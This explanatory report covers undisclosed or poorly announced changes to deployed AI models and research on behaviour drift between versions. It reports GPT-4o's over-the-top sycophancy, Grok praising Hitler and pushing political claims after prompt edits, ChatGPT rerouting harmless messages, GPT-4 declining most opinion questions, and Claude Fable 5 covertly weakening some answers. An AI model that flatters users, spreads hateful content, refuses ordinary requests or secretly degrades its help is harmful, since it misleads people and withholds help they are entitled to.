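A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a stronger version, saying the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding of the hands-on tests. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the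 problem before launch, and "slightly off" understates what they knew.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the launch process. This is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the assistant should not flatter users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Such a test was feasible. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and by the time of the rollback Tim Duffy, an independent developer, had built a small public benchmark called syco-bench.

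In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. A score can't settle whether a model is acceptable until someone decides how much sycophancy is too much, and GG, the version OpenAI was willing to go back to, was also sycophantic.

### The decision to launch

The update had good test results and A/B testers liked it, but some experts were uneasy. OpenAI launched it anyway, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call". Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers spend their careers learning to trust measurements over hunches.

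In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user argued that the company had trained the model to flatter people so that they would stay longer and eventually pay. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI also thought the change was intentional. He disagrees and attributes it to errors in training and evaluation. People who train model behaviour at several companies had told him that they were not considering user retention at all.

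Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team, and Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. If a company makes several versions of a model and favours the one people return to most, it can select for flattery without anyone having asked for it.

### How silent was it?

OpenAI announced the update, but poorly. The rollout started on Thursday, and Altman posted about it on Friday. That day, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that there was still no official changelog. OpenAI did publish a release note dated 25 April, which covered changes to memory and to problem-solving in science and maths. On personality, it mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive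 and better at guiding conversations.

A week later OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. This doesn't really contradict Altman's post on X, which would have reached his followers and the technology press, while most ChatGPT users would have opened the app and found it behaving differently. The update was public from Friday, but OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the part that mattered most to users. It couldn't have described the full extent of the flattery, since it hadn't measured it, but it could have passed on what its testers had noticed.

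OpenAI's release notes for GPT-4o usually gave little detail. When the company updated the model in August 2024, it told users that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

Employees could also refer to versions as GG and HH, but users had only the name "GPT-4o", so Lambert called the April version "GPT-4o-new". In the forum thread, one person asked for a changelog and the option to defer updates, as with Windows. Another suggested that OpenAI tag significant updates as minor versions so that people could stay on a stable one.

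### Did it reach the API?

OpenAI introduced the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` in August 2024 and defined it as pointing to the latest GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT. By that definition, developers who used the alias should have received HH.

On 25 April, however, Neowin reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. The Decoder wrote the next day that the alias "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model". OpenAI's April release note didn't mention the alias, though the March one had. The API changelog has no entry for the alias in April, but it has none for the March update either, so the missing entry is weak evidence that the alias didn't change in April.

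Neowin's report deserves more weight because it concerns this particular update, whereas The Decoder may have been repeating the alias's general definition. The alias probably did not serve HH on Friday. OpenAI could have switched it to HH over the weekend, but whether it did is unclear from the public record.

Pinned snapshots seem to have been unaffected. Cheng, a co-author of a study of sycophancy in several models, told VentureBeat that the version of GPT-4o the team had tested through the API was from late 2024. If Marlow Mutual had pinned `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, its claims tool would have worked as before. But an employee who used ChatGPT that weekend to check a draft letter to a claimant could have received unearned praise for it.

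In March, OpenAI had said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model within weeks. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024. Developers who liked the March version therefore couldn't pin it. Researchers also can't measure how sycophantic the April update was, and have to rely on screenshots and OpenAI's account.

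### Two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, the day after it began the rollback, in a short post that Willison called "relatively thin". The company blamed the training, in which it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't mention the pre-launch checks or the testers' doubts. Several of its remedies were meant to give users more choice, including a selection of default personalities and ways to adjust the model's behaviour during a conversation.

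The second explanation, on 2 May, added the dates, the thumbs signal and an account of each check. It also moved much of the blame from the flawed training recipe to the launch decision by disclosing that OpenAI had overruled a warning from its own staff. Lambert, who is critical of the release, expected people to cite the second post as one of the best summaries of how a company makes such decisions.

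The 2 May post also contained more specific promises:

- OpenAI would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
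- Some updates would go first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

### What became of the promises

OpenAI has partly kept the promise about announcements. On 12 May 2025 it published a note about a very subtle update, a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that only affected when ChatGPT called its image generator. However, it didn't mention the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 in its release notes until it had fixed the mistake. The June 2025 notes on a voice update and on o3-pro list known limitations, but the notes on the 2026 changes to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant do not. Those 2026 changes were mostly to tone and style, the kind of change that went wrong in April 2025.

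The choice of personalities did arrive. By November 2025 users could pick from options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

The promise to block launches is the hardest for outsiders to check, because release notes cover only the models that OpenAI shipped. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests in April and decided to speed up that work. They describe GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. These improvements are consistent with better tests, but they don't show whether a bad sycophancy score alone can stop a launch.

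Such a test also needs to cover the topics where sycophancy is most common. In an Anthropic study that Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept its praise in proportion when people asked for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that based its launch threshold on the average could approve a model that flatters people mainly in the conversations where they are most vulnerable.

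OpenAI also remains under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

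## What else has changed behind an unchanged model name?

The April 2025 update gave GPT-4o new weights, but a model can also start to behave very differently while its weights stay the same. Since the start of 2025, changes in system prompts, serving stacks, routers and safeguards, some deliberate and some caused by faults, have led to public complaints and then to explanations from the providers.

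### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to people who tag it in posts on Musk's social network, X. In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions caused three scandals in five months.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and its displayed "thought process" mentioned instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The line was in fact in the system prompt, which xAI let users read. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee for changing the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. It is unclear how long the line had been there.

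Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should because the prompts were open. Users could indeed check the line for themselves, but they found it only after it had gone live, and one employee had been able to change Grok's answers for everyone without a second person's approval.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that for a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with documenting the behaviour first. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white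 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly instructed Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The evidence for that wording is weak because it comes from Grok's description of its prompt, and models can generate false descriptions.

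The worst of the three incidents came in July. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added lines to its published prompt telling Grok to assume that the media's viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison at first guessed that the new lines were the cause.

xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Its staff then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what difference each one makes, and identified three lines as the main culprits. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are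 politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging, so in a hateful thread it tended to join in.

Willison noticed that the "not afraid to offend" line was missing from the entire history of the prompts xAI had published since May. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to publish them automatically whenever it deployed a new one. Until it did, the public prompts could differ from the ones Grok was using.

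Even a complete prompt wouldn't explain all of Grok's behavior. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, doubted that a prompt alone could explain the July posts, because a few lines of text can't push other companies' models that far. The Decoder also reported that by April Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. xAI might have retrained the model, but the tests can't show whether it did. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about other ways of controlling Grok.

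### Claude Code's instructions and memory

A much less provocative instruction can also do damage. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran ablations on a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The company removed the limits on 20 April.

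This was the last of three changes behind that spring's complaints about Claude Code. The first, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program and later added notices on how to switch back. Most users stayed on medium anyway, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

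The change in between was meant to save money and time, and it went wrong in a way that was hard to see:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit.
2. The provider stores a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user leaves for more than an hour, the cache expires, and the whole conversation has to go through the model again.
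3. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning when a user came back after such a break, so that there would be less to process. This was supposed to happen once per break.
4. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting reasoning at every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude carried on working but had less and less record of what it had been trying to do.

Users saw a forgetful model that repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days.

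The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March but couldn't at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Meanwhile, according to Fortune (2026), some users cancelled their subscriptions, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

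### Faults in the serving stack

Unlike the problems with Claude Code, three earlier bugs in Anthropic's serving stack affected developers who called the API directly. The bugs made several Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The dates below come from Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and from *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), InfoQ's summary of the company's later technical report.

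| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, and apparently some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August to 5 September |

The routing fault involved the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A provider can set up different servers for different window sizes, and its router then has to send each request to the right kind. From 5 August, Anthropic's router sent a small share of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share rose from 29 August and peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Customers affected in that hour got no error message. They received answers under the right model name, but those answers might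 be worse than usual.

In another fault, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused errors as the model generated tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the output contained odd characters and broken code. These symptoms were easier to recognise than a slightly worse answer, and Anthropic resolved the fault within days.

The sampling fault was the most subtle. Before picking a token, the software often narrows the choice to the *k* tokens with the highest scores, a step called top-*k*. Sorting the whole vocabulary takes time, so engineers can use a faster, approximate version that may occasionally miss a token that belongs on the list. A program called a compiler translates the code for this step into instructions for the chip. The compiler for Anthropic's TPU servers had a hidden bug, so the instructions for approximate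 top-*k* did not always match the code. The software could therefore choose from a bad list even when the model had scored the tokens correctly.

In Marlow's claims tool, the model gives one claim a 73% probability of "pay" and a 27% probability of "query". If the software wrongly drops "pay" from the list on one request in 20, the tool always answers "query" on those requests. Over many similar claims, the share marked "pay" then falls from 73% to about 69%. That is about four fewer payments per 100 claims, which is well within the normal variation from one week to the next.

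Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's own checks detected them. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing fault began, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. On 9 September it said that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It published the 16% figure in its technical report on 17 September. Both statements can be true, since the first covers a month and the second an hour, but a customer who had run an important job on 31 August would have needed the hourly figure.

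Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving worse models at busy times. The company denied this and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed technical account makes the denial more believable, though outsiders couldn't inspect the servers. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and has to check every infrastructure change on all three. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether that flexibility was worth it. Mike Hearn, a programmer, pointed out that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug printed its outputs but didn't check them automatically.

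The last line of the incident log lists the Claude API among the affected services. Developers could not have avoided the problem by pinning a snapshot of Sonnet 4.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began deliberately sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had said on 2 September that the company would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

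Users discovered the router in operation later that month. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September and describes tests in which messages meant for GPT-5 went to an undocumented model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`. The Decoder reported that, according to this analysis, even harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Users also found what seemed to be a second hidden model, for requests that might be illegal.

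The routing differed from what OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI had said that acute distress would trigger it, but Nick Turley now spoke of the broader category of "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI had also promised a reasoning model, but the name `gpt-5-chat-safety` suggests a chat model. The word "undisclosed" in Lex's title is therefore only partly fair, because OpenAI had announced a router but not how widely it would apply.

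People who had chosen GPT-4o, many of them paying subscribers, were especially upset. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the router off and that it wasn't clear when it had switched models. One user called the menu of models "basically UI theater". ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users first had to suspect a switch and then ask about the right message.

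OpenAI didn't publish the share of messages it rerouted, but a month later its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often the most serious subjects come up. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, suicidal thoughts in 0.05%, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%. Even with no overlap, that adds up to 0.09%, or about one message in 1,100. If users were right that everyday personal messages also set off the router, the share of messages rerouted was higher.

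Such a router will probably flag many harmless messages even if its detector is good. If 90 out of 100,000 messages are serious, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags just 0.5% of the rest would catch 81 serious messages and flag about 500 harmless ones. Roughly six out of seven switches would then be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease.

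OpenAI had a serious reason to accept some false alarms. In its own study, mental health experts compared the models' responses in difficult conversations and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But that update came out on 3 October, after users had discovered the router, and the results don't include `gpt-5-chat-safety`. They support moving vulnerable users off GPT-4o better than they support the router as it worked in September.

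OpenAI could have kept the router and shown a notice whenever it switched models. That would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not the one from adults who wanted the model they had picked.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that secretly weakened some of its answers. The safeguard was there from launch, so this was not an update. But under the same model name, users could get either normal or weakened answers, and they had no way to tell which they were getting.

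The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, for instance with building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity openly passed such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This one left Fable in place and limited how useful it was. Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording from the system card, the long safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. It named three possible methods:

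- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones attached to the model, and leaves most of the original weights alone.

Anthropic had some trouble making this work. The revised version of its *System Card* (2026) says early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what the company called "apparent distress". The company said the version it launched did not increase such distress.

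Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests or more. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been about 3%. Most customers, including Marlow, would not have been affected.

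The company disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, and within hours researchers and developers were protesting. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Lambert, who also does research on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model for his work in this way, and described Anthropic as "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its lead by continuing to use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's, although Anthropic said the safeguard would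 not affect most AI research.

Howard's objection would apply to an open refusal too, while Lambert's was more about the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible filters, however frustrating they were. Those filters were far more intrusive. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to the older model.

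Anthropic said it added the hidden safeguard because it feared that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good protection, although it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* inferred that the company was thinking particularly of rivals in China. The policy serves both commercial and safety motives, so we can't tell from the policy alone which mattered more.

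In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that it kept the safeguard secret so it could launch sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it earlier, with very few false alarms. This makes sense as engineering, but a researcher whose request did trigger a false alarm would get a deliberately weakened answer and might blame their own idea when it failed.

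On 10 June, Anthropic told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it published a revised system card. In Claude's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. The API returns the same kind of refusal as it does for a request that triggers the biology classifier. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

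### Decisions and faults

Anthropic chose to hide the Fable safeguard, OpenAI chose to route messages without a notice, and someone at xAI chose to edit Grok's prompt in February and again in May. Because these changes were deliberate, whoever made them could have announced them beforehand. The companies could at least have required a second person to approve each change, which might have stopped both Grok edits.

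A company can't announce a bug it doesn't know about, so Anthropic's server faults, the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, and the return of Grok's old instructions in July are better judged by how soon the company noticed and how fully it explained the problem. The most shocking fault got the fastest response, with xAI shutting down Grok's replies after 16 hours. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the reasoning bug and 30 to fix the routing fault. A chatbot praising Hitler is easy to notice, but slightly worse code can be mistaken for normal variation in a model's output.

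Users could often tell that something was wrong but were much less able to tell why. Willison suspected the wrong lines in Grok's prompt, even though xAI was publishing its prompts at the time. Claude's users correctly noticed a decline in 2025, but if Anthropic's report is accurate, many were wrong about the motive. Only the provider has the logs and the code, so the public explanation of nearly every case here relies on the responsible company's own account.

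That makes a company's general assurances important, and Anthropic's became harder to rely on. It wrote in its April 2026 account of the Claude Code problems, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it launched Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model intentionally for certain requests. Anthropic could reply that the April statement was about cutting quality to save money or computing power, and that it disclosed the exception in the system card. But a customer reading the April statement would not have guessed that an exception was possible.

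Most of these changes happened in consumer products (Grok's replies on X, ChatGPT and Claude Code). Anthropic's server faults also affected pinned snapshots on the API, but they were accidental. The Fable safeguard apparently applied there too, but it was in place when the model was released. Outsiders have measured other changes on APIs that remain unexplained. None of the cases that providers have explained involves a company deliberately changing a pinned model after release without saying so.

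## How much does behaviour shift between versions, and do earlier tests still hold?

The results of Marlow's test on 2,000 old claims apply to the model its staff tested. To find out whether they also hold for the next version, or for the same version a year later, someone has to ask both the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers have been doing this since 2023, but mostly with versions that had different names, so their results are better evidence about announced updates than about silent ones.

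### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each version answered correctly or, for the sensitive and opinion questions, how often it answered directly.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
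|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84% | 51% | 50% | 76% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 84% | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Opinion questions answered | 98% | 22% | 94% | 97% |
| Questions needing several facts | 1% | 38% | 23% | 14% |
| Code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| US medical exam | 87% | 82% | 54% | 55% |
| Visual puzzles | 25% | 27% | 11% | 14% |

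(A number is "happy" if you can keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits and end up at 1.)

These shifts were much larger than chance variation. When Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice on the opinion questions, 2.8% of the answers changed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. About 27% of the answers changed between the two versions.

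However, OpenAI offered both versions at the same time as dated snapshots, so the study did not show a silent change. A developer who had pinned the March version would not have seen these changes. Only people using the app or a moving alias could have switched versions without choosing to.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. Fine-tuning affects which abilities a model uses in response to a given prompt, so a new version may still be able to do something that the old prompt no longer brings out.

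The criticism of the prime-number test was well founded. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly been guessing. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change looked like a large drop in accuracy.

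Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the drop from 84% to 51% comes from this fairer test. But even 84% doesn't require much arithmetic. About two-thirds of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5, so you would also score about 84% by calling those composite and everything else prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which explains why the March version did so much worse on their composites.

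The code result has a similar problem. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the code did not run as delivered. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs was 52% for the earlier version and 70% for the June version.

The decline on the happy numbers task is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 wrote about 2,160 characters per answer in March and 10 in June. Without the instruction, the March version got only 27% right, so its accuracy depended on writing out its working, which the June version had mostly stopped doing. This is consistent with a change in behaviour rather than ability, but a developer whose program relied on that instruction still lost the correct answers.

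The study shows that within three months a new version of GPT-4 could fail to follow an instruction that the earlier version had followed, add text around its output and decline most opinion questions. Any of these changes could break a program, even though the study doesn't show that GPT-4 became less capable. Marlow's tool is built to read a single word, so "**pay**" in bold type might be enough to make it fail.

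### Prompts that stop working

Developers often spend days adjusting a prompt to work well with one version of a model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested what happens to such prompts when the model changes. They asked five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family to label online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts and two collections of comments. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons across the prompts and collections. Accuracy fell in 47 of these (58.8%), including 33 where it fell by more than five points.

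The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, because accuracy would fall about half the time even if updates moved it up or down at random. Some of the pairs also compare a chat model with an older kind of text-completion model, which is a bigger change than most updates. And in one collection only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have been right 95.9% of the time and beaten every model in the study. However, Ma and colleagues saw similar results with F1, a measure on which it is harder to score well by always giving the same answer.

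When OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from its March 2023 snapshot to the June one, the simplest prompt lost 9.6 points of accuracy on one dataset, while a prompt with two worked examples gained about four. The best prompt for one version may therefore be a poor choice for the next.

An average can also hide many individual changes. Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, and even updates that improved overall accuracy nearly always introduced at least one new error. At that rate, an update would make about 218 of Marlow's 2,000 answers wrong, although it might correct just as many others. Marlow also couldn't easily guess which answers to check. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that worked for every update.

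Newer models still get output formats wrong. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

### A newer version can be a much harsher judge

Some of the largest recent shifts appear when models do peer review, judging whether a scientific paper deserves publication. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty models papers that were under review for ICLR 2027, a major AI conference. On an initial sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% as worth accepting. Three later Opus versions accepted 46%, 54% and then 17%, and Opus 5.5, released about seven months after Opus 4.6, accepted 12%. Among the human reviews of the same papers, 31% favoured acceptance.

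In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions. Running the same version again on the initial sample changed the verdict on at most five papers.

When Guo told the models that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%, while Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose further, to 92%. Part of the difference came from the reviews. After Guo rewrote the critiques in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. A third model checked a sample and found that the papers' text supported most of the criticisms from both.

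The two versions agreed much more on how to rank the papers than on how many to accept. Across 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical order), but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. If Marlow's next model behaved like this, it might put claims in roughly the same order of suspicion but send far more of them to "investigate". Marlow would then have more need to adjust the cut-off than to replace the model.

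Guo ran the models through the companies' programming tools, which add their own instructions. Replacing Claude Code's system prompt with a single line cut Opus 4.6's share from 82% to 57%. The versions still differed by 43 points, so the tool's instructions account for only part of the gap.

### The same name, months later

Before blaming an update for changed answers, it helps to know how much a model's answers vary without one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models the same questions about moral dilemmas days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. Luna's average position on the dilemmas hardly moved, so the changed answers largely cancelled out. If Marlow's model were as variable as Luna, rerunning the 2,000 claims would change about 290 answers without any update.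 Most insurance claims are probably easier to settle than a moral dilemma, so the real number should be lower.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports the most careful long-term test of a pinned snapshot. In September 2025, Facchini asked `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Exactly a year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same snapshot. Each round consisted of 5,400 requests.

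In 2025 the model offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and in 2026 the gap was €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by an amount that chance alone would produce about once in 200 tries. But no single effect passed the strictest test, and Facchini chose the hypothesis only after collecting both sets of data. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses.

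`claude-fable-5-1` changed more clearly, and in much less time. Between September and October 2026, the advantage it gave to elite founders nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, and this result did pass the strict test. In the October run, the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the rest took only 18, which suggests that the serving conditions changed partway through. Anthropic's promise about model IDs doesn't cover the serving stack, so such a change wouldn't necessarily break it. But Facchini tested the model only once in each month, so it is unclear how much its results vary between runs. GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model showed no reliable change over the same five weeks.

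Other reports of pinned models changing are weaker. A supplement to Huang's study describes drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks, but the published breakdown of one effect rests on only 11 matched groups of questions. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) attributes a changed result on a pinned GPT-4o snapshot to a silent update. The result was clearly positive in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight runs in June. A changed model would be unlikely to produce exactly zero every time. A broken step in the experiment, such as a program that could no longer read the model's scores, seems at least as likely.

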